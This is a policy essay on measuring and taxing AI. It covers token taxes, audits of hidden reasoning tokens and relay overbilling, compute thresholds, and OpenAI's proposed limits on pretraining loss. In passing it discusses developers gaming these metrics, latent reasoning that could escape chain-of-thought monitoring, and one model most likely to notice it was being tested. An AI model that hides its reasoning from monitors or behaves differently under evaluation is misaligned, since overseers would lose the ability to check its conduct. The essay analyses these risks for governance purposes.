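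A tax could avoid all four units. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists token taxes alongside taxes on AI revenue, computer equipment and data centres' electricity. According to Leddy, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed an electricity tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. A new tokenizer would lower this tax only if the chips did less work. But the tax would fall on much more than AI, because data centres also use electricity for other work, such as storing photographs.

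A legislature that still wanted to count tokens could require every company to count its text with the same public tokenizer, whichever one its models use. Developers would then no longer control how much text counts as one token. But the chosen tokenizer would still produce more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others, and lawmakers would need separate rules for images and sound.

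## Audit studies: can hidden reasoning tokens be counted?

A standard public tokenizer would help an auditor only if they could read the text, and most of what a reasoning model writes never leaves the provider's servers. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows the usage record for one question put to OpenAI's o4-mini. The record lists 2,950 output tokens, but only 326 of them are in the answer. The other 2,624 are hidden reasoning tokens, which the model generated while working out the answer.

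Users pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see. OpenAI states in its documentation that it bills these tokens as output tokens, and Google also charges for both reasoning and output tokens.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why providers hide their models' reasoning. Competitors could train models on it, attackers could use it to get around safeguards, and it may contain users' private information. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 therefore return only a summary, while Anthropic shows part of the reasoning. The worry about competitors is well founded, since training on R1's worked solutions greatly improved small models.

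A model's answer alone gives little indication of how long it reasoned. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 how many arrangements of nine letters satisfied a list of constraints. On low effort, the model gave a wrong answer after about 11,000 reasoning tokens. On high effort, it gave the right answer after about 22,000. Both answers were a single number, so a reader couldn't tell from them that one had taken about twice as much reasoning.

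### Who gains from a wrong count

A provider that bills by the token earns more if it reports more tokens. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens and a job takes 12,500. The honest bill is 12.5 cents. If the provider reports 15,000, it collects 15 cents for the same work. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show that per-token pricing creates this incentive and that users can't prove they were overcharged.

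Providers that bill by the token gain by overcounting, but a token tax would give them a reason to undercount. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose such a tax in *Position* and expect that providers who cheat will typically overcharge customers while underreporting tokens to the government. Requiring the same figure on the invoice and the tax return would remove much of the incentive to cheat. With a flat tax of $1 per million tokens and a price of $10 per million, leaving a million tokens off both documents would save the provider $1 in tax but lose it $10 in sales.

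That protection disappears when nobody pays by the token, as with subscriptions, free products and a company's internal use. It would also be weak if usage above a threshold triggered oversight, because staying below the threshold might be worth far more to a company than the lost sales.

Providers also decide how much their models reason, and *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) shows that they have an incentive to choose the amount strategically. Even an accurate count can therefore include reasoning that the customer didn't need. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes that an audit check whether the number of hidden tokens is plausible and whether those tokens contributed to the answer.

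### Five audits and what they need

Researchers have tested several kinds of audit. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) checks the count for text the user can see. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks hidden reasoning using data the provider supplies about it. Wang and colleagues predict the hidden count from the question and answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for services that deliberately lengthen visible answers. Zhang and colleagues test whether a customer received the level of reasoning effort they paid for.

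| Audit | What the auditor must be given | Detection | False alarms | Direction tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artola Velasco and colleagues | The model's probabilities for each next token | One to three extra tokens per answer, within about 70 answers | Capped at 5%; none in the tests | Too many tokens |
| Sun and colleagues | Numerical fingerprints of the hidden reasoning | 94.7% when fabricated tokens were three times the real ones; 40.1% when 10% were forged | 12% and 17% in its two component checks | Too many tokens |
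| Wang and colleagues | Questions, answers and a sample of full reasoning for training | 58% to 88% of predictions within 33% of the true count, with the better auditing models | Not reported | Designed for too many tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing beyond ordinary access | 85.1% on average | Under 2% | Answers made too long |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing beyond ordinary access | 96.3% of services that secretly lowered the effort failed | None | Too little or too much effort |

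None of these studies tested a provider that reported fewer tokens than its model had generated, which is the case that matters most for a tax.

### When the text is visible

Even visible text can have more than one token count. A model might generate the word "Damascus" as two tokens or four, and only the provider sees which.

The statistical audit uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally need to write a given answer. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by

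1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens)

where λ is a small weight. If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero and the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever passes 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the audit runs. For one Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. Ignoring random variation, one extra token per answer would multiply the score by 1.07 each time, so it would pass 20 after 45 answers. Three extra tokens per answer would take it there after 16.

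An auditor could look for under-reporting by reversing the subtraction, but would probably find little, because the usual way of dividing a text into tokens already uses close to the fewest possible tokens. The tests used small open models and simulated providers. A commercial developer would have to give the auditor access to its model.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also propose avoiding the audit by charging per character. They prove that a pricing rule removes the incentive to misreport how a text was divided into tokens only if the price is proportional to the number of characters. Senator Kelly's bill has a similar advantage because it counts bytes. However, customers still can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

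### When the reasoning is hidden

CoIn requires the provider to commit to its evidence before the audit begins. The provider converts each hidden token, and each block of several hundred tokens, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines these lists into a single short code, called a hash, and gives the hash to the auditor. If the provider later changed any list, the lists would no longer match the hash.

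The auditor asks for a sample of the lists and checks them against the code. Two small neural networks then test whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. With the smallest blocks tested, an honest provider revealed the lists for 38% of its blocks on average, and under 4% of the tokens themselves.

An auditor can check many answers, so a 40.1% chance of catching a 10% forgery in one audit becomes a 92% chance of catching it at least once in five independent audits. False alarms would also accumulate, so the auditor would need to compare the failure rate with that of a provider known to be honest.

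CoIn is much less useful against under-reporting, because the code shows that the provider hasn't changed the reasoning it submitted, but not that it submitted all of it. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by matching signed receipts one-to-one with calls to the model, which can reveal a missing call, though the provider still has to cooperate.

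Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, needs no evidence about the particular answer being audited. They trained small language models on questions, answers and the length of the reasoning in between, using data from DeepSeek's R1 and a model distilled from it. The models estimate the reasoning length for new questions. On general questions, 88% of the estimates were within a third of the true count, compared with about 60% on maths, coding and medicine.

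A tax authority would care more about the annual total than about any one answer, and overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in a total. With the better auditing models, the predicted total for a whole test set was off by 5% to 17%. If a provider underreported its tokens by 25% on every answer, most individual reports might look plausible, but the total would stand out in most of these subjects.

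This assumes that the model being audited still reasons like the one that produced the training data. If a developer taught its model to reach the same answers with half as much reasoning, PALACE would predict twice the true count, and an honest provider would appear to be under-reporting. The auditor would have to get new training data from the provider after every significant update.

Hoque and colleagues tested the statistical audit, CoIn and PALACE against dishonest providers and found that all three could accept inflated counts because they relied on evidence the provider controlled.

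### Tests that need no help from the provider

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a service with itself. Some companies, known as relays, resell access to other developers' models, and customers can't see what a relay does with their requests. The auditor sends a relay the same problem at the high effort setting that the customer pays for and at low effort, in random order. If the relay handles both requests the same way, each is equally likely to get the better answer, and the high-effort request would get it seven times in a row less than 1% of the time.

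Seven real relays went through 89 of these audits and failed 20. In nine of the failures, the relay seemed to deliver less reasoning than the customer had paid for. In the other 11, it seemed to deliver more than the customer had requested, which raises a bill based on tokens. One such relay charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as a relay that followed the instruction.

The test works only if more effort produces visibly better answers, and it wasn't practical for seven of the 27 models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved even the hardest problems in most of the test sets on low effort. The researchers also ruled out Claude Fable 5.2 because an audit would cost more than $10, which is a reasonable limit for an ordinary customer, but a tax authority could easily afford more. A bigger problem for a tax is that the test shows only whether the two settings differ, not how many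 tokens either used.

Chen and colleagues also compare pairs of requests, one of which asks for a longer answer. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them. They flagged seven of 15 real services for behaviour consistent with padding. The method assumes that there are no hidden tokens and that the provider counts the visible ones correctly, so it cannot check a reasoning model's bill.

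Input tokens are easier to check because the customer wrote the text. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared its own token counts with those reported by ten services and found billing inaccuracies. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official services. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. At the six relays where the researchers could see account balances, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. An invoice can therefore be arithmetically correct even if nobody can explain its token count. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added text to the requests or had only changed the count.

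### A fallback when the audit fails

Providers already record tokens for each request, and Ansari expects a regulator could require such records soon. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the numbers independently. If that failed, the authority would charge a *norm tax*, based on the average number of tokens a model of that type uses. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues describe both the outside audits and the norm tax as unsolved problems.

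The norm tax can reward a provider for failing an audit. If the norm is 5,000 tokens per request and the authority applies it whenever a provider's report is implausibly low, a provider whose model uses 8,000 would pay less tax by failing the audit than by passing it. The authority could fix this by setting the norm well above average token use, as long as honest providers had a quick way to appeal.

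### Reasoning that produces few or no tokens

All these methods assume that the model writes its reasoning down, even if nobody outside can read it. Researchers have also built models that do some of their reasoning in their internal states, a technique called *latent reasoning*.

An ordinary language model turns its internal state into one token, adds that token to the text and starts the next step from there. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, that instead feeds its internal state straight back into itself for several steps. On a test of logical planning, this version got 97.0% right with an average of 14 steps and tokens combined, compared with 77.5% and 49 tokens when the model wrote out its reasoning. On school maths problems, feeding the state back also made the reasoning shorter,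 but accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

Another approach is to run the same layers of the model several times before it produces each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters this way. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions, up to the point where it used as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests.

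A token count misses this extra work, and a FLOP estimate based on the model's size can be far too low. Geiping and colleagues' model has 3.5 billion parameters, so the formula in the first section gives 7 × 10^9 FLOP per token. At the highest workload, the true figure is about 10^11, about 14 times as much, because the model uses many of its parameters repeatedly. A regulator would have to count the operations the chips performed instead of relying on the model's size.

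Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to FLOP as a tax base partly because better engineering can halve the operations behind 1,000 tokens without changing the value of the text. Latent reasoning, by contrast, can sharply reduce the number of tokens without changing the number of operations or the value of the answer.

If a model reasoned without generating tokens, CoIn would have no written reasoning to sample. PALACE might predict thousands of hidden tokens where there were none and flag an accurate report as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues' test could still work, because it compares only the quality of the answers.

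None of the audit studies identifies a commercial model that relies on latent reasoning, although they weren't designed to look for one. The leading models they examined still generate many reasoning tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, used 15,680 on one long arithmetic problem, even on low effort. But a token count does not measure the computation used for each token, so an outsider could not easily tell if a developer had begun to combine latent and written reasoning.

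### Could a token tax make reasoning less readable?

A flat token tax would favour latent reasoning. At $1 per million tokens, the tax on a job with 10,000 tokens of written reasoning and a 2,500-token answer would be 1.25 cents. If the model did the same reasoning internally, the tax would fall to 0.25 cents, even if the chips did as much work. This suggests that developers would respond by moving reasoning out of the text, though none of the studies above tests that.

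The response would matter for safety as well as revenue, because developers and auditors can search written reasoning for signs of deception or dangerous plans, but can't yet read a model's internal states nearly as well. A milder response would be to train models to write in shorthand, which could also be harder to follow.

The tax might make little difference. Developers already have a reason to cut tokens because each one costs money to generate, and a small tax would add only slightly to that cost. They also have a reason to keep written reasoning, since they use it to find faults in their own models. As with other ways of gaming a flat tax, the temptation would grow as prices fell.

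A tax on the price of the whole answer would avoid the problem, because the price need not change when the reasoning moves inside the model. A tax on the bytes in the finished answer would also avoid it, and a tax on operations would too if the authority could measure them.

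## Developers' disclosures: capable models below the thresholds

A developer can lower a token count without weakening its model by switching to longer tokens or unwritten reasoning. Defenders of compute thresholds think training compute is harder to game. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue that a developer that cuts compute to avoid a rule will generally get a less capable model, which poses less risk. They recommend compute as a first filter.

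Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Hooker's examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so by the formula in the first section, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much compute.

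Heim and Koessler's argument compares training runs by one developer at one moment. If the developer halves a planned run and changes nothing else, the model will be weaker. Hooker compares models from different developers and different years. A law applies one threshold to all of these models, so compute must also predict capability across developers and years, and it does that much less reliably.

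Dean Ball, the policy writer who wrote about decentralised training, adds that compute is expensive, so developers try to use less of it whether or not a law counts it. A low count may therefore reflect an effort to save money rather than to avoid oversight. Avoidance is also cheaper as a result, because a developer that shrinks a training run to stay under a threshold spends less on chips, as in the illustration of compute notches.

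Some ways to recover lost capability take hardly any training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites tools such as web search and coding environments. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, with no difference in training.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep their training totals secret, so for years outsiders could test these arguments only on open or older models. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on social media that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, and that many took considerably less. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress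 to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the disclosure the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Another Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that he also said a developer that put no limits on its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

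That is a serious problem for the American laws, because their definitions leave out any model below 10^26 FLOP, however capable it is. Anthropic apparently released several capable models below that threshold in 2026 without trying to avoid it. McCandlish also said that the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. This suggests that experiments are another uncounted input. The EU's counting rules exclude experiments that only taught the engineers something. Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP on such experiments and learns how to make a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP as good as one of 2 × 10^26 would have been. The finished model would appear to have needed little compute,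 although a smaller company could not have afforded the experiments behind it.

McCandlish gave no figure for any model and didn't say which models were below the threshold. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish's wording allows the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above it. Nesov guesses that both are, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that the models below it are Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

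Anthropic also published no accounting method. backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, but it is unclear whether they count synthetic data or teacher models. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, a total under 10^26 FLOP could depend on a teacher whose training took much more. Opus 4.8 would still be a capable model below the threshold, but it would be weaker evidence of how efficiently Anthropic can train a frontier model from scratch.

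### What outsiders can estimate

Outside estimates for the same company had mostly been higher. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, and notes that this is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend for training compute would predict. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26. Kaplan's chart shows the same pretraining loss for Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so these two guesses, which differ by a factor of about three, may well concern the same pretrained model.

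Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP as well. If most of them were under 10^26, as Nesov now thinks, that estimate was at least three times too high. Nesov had made a careful estimate from prices, chip performance and likely profit margins, but each step allows a wide range of answers.

For other leading developers, the public mostly has estimates of this sort. Even a perfect estimate might not match the legal total, because Epoch AI counts the compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, which the EU includes if the data are private. A model that Epoch AI put at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore exceed 10^25 under the EU's rules even if Epoch AI's figure were correct.

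Forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold are uncertain for the same reason. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) projects, with 90% intervals, that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The projection assumes that training runs keep growing. If developers can stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, the second range is probably too high.

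Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, and that number would not grow rapidly. Hooker prefers moving thresholds too. They keep a regulator's workload steady, but a very efficient model could still fall outside one, and a single very large run by one company would raise the threshold for everyone else.

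### Would a cluster show up?

Nobody has shown that models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosures are slight evidence against clustering at 10^26. A developer trying to stay below the threshold would want to finish just under it, since using less compute gives up some capability, but many Claude models finished considerably lower. Anthropic also had little to gain from staying below the threshold. It has asked for a lower one, and if Mythos is above 10^26, the company already has duties under California's law.

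The lack of a visible cluster is very weak evidence that developers across the industry are not limiting training runs to stay below the threshold. Suppose there were exact figures for 40 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and three more developers had cut back larger runs to finish just below 10^26. An analyst looking for a cluster would count the models in a band below the threshold, and that band has to be about as wide as the errors in the figures.

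| Width of the band below 10^26 | Models expected there anyway | With the three that cut back | Chance of that many without any cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | About 4 | 1.4% |
| 30%, the EU's tolerance | 3.1 | About 6 | 9% |
| A factor of 3, as in the outside guesses | 9.5 | 12 or 13 | 17% to 25% |

Three developers would be enough to raise suspicion if analysts had exact figures, but with outside estimates the same three would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Secrecy is a bigger problem here than the small number of models, and regulators could address it by collecting totals in confidence. The table also makes detection look easier than it would be, because it assumes that the analyst knows how many models to expect without the rule. Tax researchers estimate the equivalent number from thousands of returns.

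Rising efficiency makes the expected number even harder to estimate. Nesov estimates that the pretraining improvements of 2026 are worth about a factor of three in compute. A developer that used them to match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold. This would look like bunching even if the developer wasn't trying to avoid the threshold.

A low compute total alone is therefore not evidence of gaming. An investigator would need evidence of why the developer chose that total, such as a planning document that gives the threshold as the reason for a run's size, or a run stopped early at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP while the developer's chips sat idle. Unusually high capability for the amount of compute is a reason to investigate, but Anthropic's models probably have that too.

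### Should the American threshold be 10^25?

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish wants rules to consider a model's capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on November 30 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said this was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. The rule would therefore cover developers of much less capable systems. Big companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, so a safety rule could end up protecting the companies already in the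 lead.

Sacks is right that fixed costs are proportionally larger for smaller training runs. At the chip speeds in the European Commission's examples, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 2,600 H100s for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $11 million, compared with $112 million for 10^26. If compliance cost $5 million, an invented figure, it would equal nearly half the chip cost of the smaller run and about 4% of the chip cost of the larger one.

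Four days after Sacks made his comparison with 10^27 FLOP, however, Anthropic said that some models that advanced the frontier had used less than a tenth of that compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore closer to the frontier than his comparison suggested, at least for the most efficient developer.

Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, and a revenue test like the $500 million one in the state laws would exempt most of the firms Sacks is worried about, even if their models were dangerous. Companies that offer their models in Europe already face a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so their extra cost would come mainly from differences between the European rules and the proposed ones.

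McCandlish argues that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The rule would then cover more Claude models, but Anthropic wouldn't necessarily bear a heavier burden than other developers. Marx's findings on charities suggest that part of the cost arises only the first time a threshold is crossed, and newcomers would still face that cost.

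Anthropic has the better argument about which models the rule should cover. Sacks's concern about cost is reasonable, but a revenue test would mostly address it. Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily, though. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as in the older estimate from the first section, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in about two and a half years. If Nesov's factor of three recurred every year, they would offset it in about two.

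### A limit on prediction error

Since better methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can do, another option is to measure the result of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by *pretraining loss*, the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is

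loss = −(1/N) × Σ log q(actual token)

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. Developers measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 40% to 47% and then 48%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before.

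Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to today's main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning.

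A loss limit deals with the main weakness of a FLOP threshold. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the model's FLOP count falls, but the loss limit would still apply.

### Why loss misses some capable models

Kaplan replied that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In the same reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses since 2023, and 机器之心 gives the figures. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

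| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within one company. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

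A FLOP count includes the operations used for reinforcement learning but gives them no extra weight, and it misses improvements in method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A measure of pretraining progress would therefore have shown little change over a period in which OpenAI's models learned to reason.

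Kaplan also worries that a loss limit would lead developers to put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models, because they couldn't improve pre-training. That reinforcement learning uses thousands of tasks, and a mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Among four Claude models that went through post-training together, the smallest scored 3.19 on an automated test of misaligned behaviour and the largest scored 2.67, where lower is better. This gives the worry some support, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. If the pattern is real, a loss limit could make models more dangerous, much as Japan's fuel-economy classes made cars heavier.

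OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. Models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that finding but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

### A score that costs little to worsen

To game a loss limit, a developer would raise the measured loss so that a good model looked like a poor predictor, whereas gaming a compute threshold means lowering the compute count. Kaplan thinks raising the loss would be easy, because changes to the last stage of pre-training or to the training objective can do it without making the finished model worse. Customers pay for the finished model and never see the loss, so the developer would sacrifice almost nothing by raising it.

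*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because the logarithm of a zero probability is unbounded. A milder distortion, giving one token in a thousand a probability of one in a billion, would raise the average loss by about 0.02, nearly as much as OpenAI's models improved in a typical year before 2026.

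Auditors would spot a missing letter at once. Larsen and colleagues are more worried about changes with an ordinary purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens together or adopting an unusual tokenizer. As with low compute, it might be impossible to tell whether such a change was gaming.

The choice of tokenizer affects a model's loss per token, even when developers report it honestly. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose a model's total error on a 1,000-token passage is 900, for a loss of 0.90. If another tokenizer splits the same passage into 1,350 tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss is 0.67, which is past the whole range that Pachocki flagged. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,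 and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its published curve may not correct for the change.

Dividing the total error by the number of bytes would remove this problem, just as a byte count does for a tax. Developers would also need to test on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could compile a shared dataset fairly easily.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan thinks a capability score is harder to fake because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie. This reasoning applies less well to internal models than to models on sale, because internal models have no customers. Anthropic's strongest model in November was internal and scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model the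 company had released.

### Whether an imperfect limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but still favour a loss limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to catch the worst gaming, partly by reading the training code and data, and partly by giving a suspect model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. The companies could then amend the standard.

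Larsen and colleagues are more worried that a developer held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, draws the same point from Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of discovered but unused improvements an overhang. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capability could jump most of the way back to the old trend. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, which would be much harder to measure than loss or FLOP.

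Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outdoes the best human researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. In that case, every developer could report its loss honestly and stay within the agreed limit while capabilities kept rising. They take this as a reason to add further limits later, and they think the benefit of any shared standard probably outweighs the risk that companies will treat this one as enough.

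## Audit experiments and outside records: what limits misreporting

Every limit discussed so far, whether on tokens, FLOP or prediction error, relies on a number the developer measures and reports. Taxpayers also report their own income, and an experiment in Denmark shows when they report it accurately.

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. Auditors thoroughly checked a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. A year later, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

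People hid almost none of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported to the tax authority, but they hid a substantial share of the income that only they reported. Overall evasion was still low because third parties reported about 95% of all income. Even if people had hidden 40% of the rest, that would have been only 2% of all income. After an audit or a threatening letter, people declared more self-reported income, but they didn't change how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported. Higher tax rates increased evasion only slightly.

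Because the audits were random, they measure evasion across the whole population, not just among people who look suspicious. They miss whatever auditors can't find, such as cash payments that left no record. The random letters show that expecting an audit is enough to change what people declare. The experiment provides weaker evidence about third-party reporting, which wasn't randomized. Employers report wages and nobody reports a plumber's cash jobs, but these kinds of income also differ in other ways.

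### A French reform that asked for less detail

A reform of the French wealth tax came closer to isolating the effect of reporting. Until 2011, taxpayers had to list and value each asset. The reform let people with less than €3 million report only their totals, and in 2013 the government lowered that limit to €2.57 million. The 2013 change affected what people near the new limit had to report, but not the tax they owed.

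Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2024), in *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*, found that taxpayers did not bunch at levels of wealth where only the tax rate rose. Bunching appeared below €3 million in 2011, then disappeared in 2013, when new bunching formed below €2.57 million. The tax rate already rose at €1.3 million in 2009 and 2010, without any visible response. In 2011, €1.3 million became the threshold for having to file, and taxpayers just above it became scarce.

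The researchers compared people near the €2.57 million limit with slightly richer people whom the change didn't affect. The reported wealth of those near the limit grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly, a reduction of a fifth from the normal growth rate. About 15% of those who had been just below the limit caused most of this reduction. The effect built up over time because people who left out some wealth one year had to leave out more the next. By 2017, 35% of the taxpayers expected in the affected bracket were missing from it.

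Garbinti and colleagues couldn't observe true wealth, but they infer that these people misreported it because their labour and capital income, which third parties reported, didn't fall. People who bunched also owned relatively more housing, which is easy to undervalue, and tended to return to the detailed form after large gains on financial assets.

No third party reported wealth in France, so the study is evidence that detailed reports limit misreporting, not that outside records do. A report giving only a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP resembles the simplified French return. A report that listed the parameters, tokens, chips and running time for each stage of training would give an inspector many more figures to compare. It would take little extra work, since the developer already has those figures.

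### Who could report on an AI developer

An employer is a good third party for reporting wages because it knows the exact amount and wants to record it, since wages reduce its taxable profit. None of the candidate third parties for AI is quite as good.

Cloud providers come closest to supplying an outside record of a developer's computation. They bill customers for chip time, and Irwin and colleagues note that providers already collect data on how much computation customers use and for what kind of work. But some leading developers own their data centres, and Google both develops models and sells cloud services. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that does both, but that company would then be reporting on itself. Separate companies can also have financial ties. Amazon, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and has invested billions of dollars in it.

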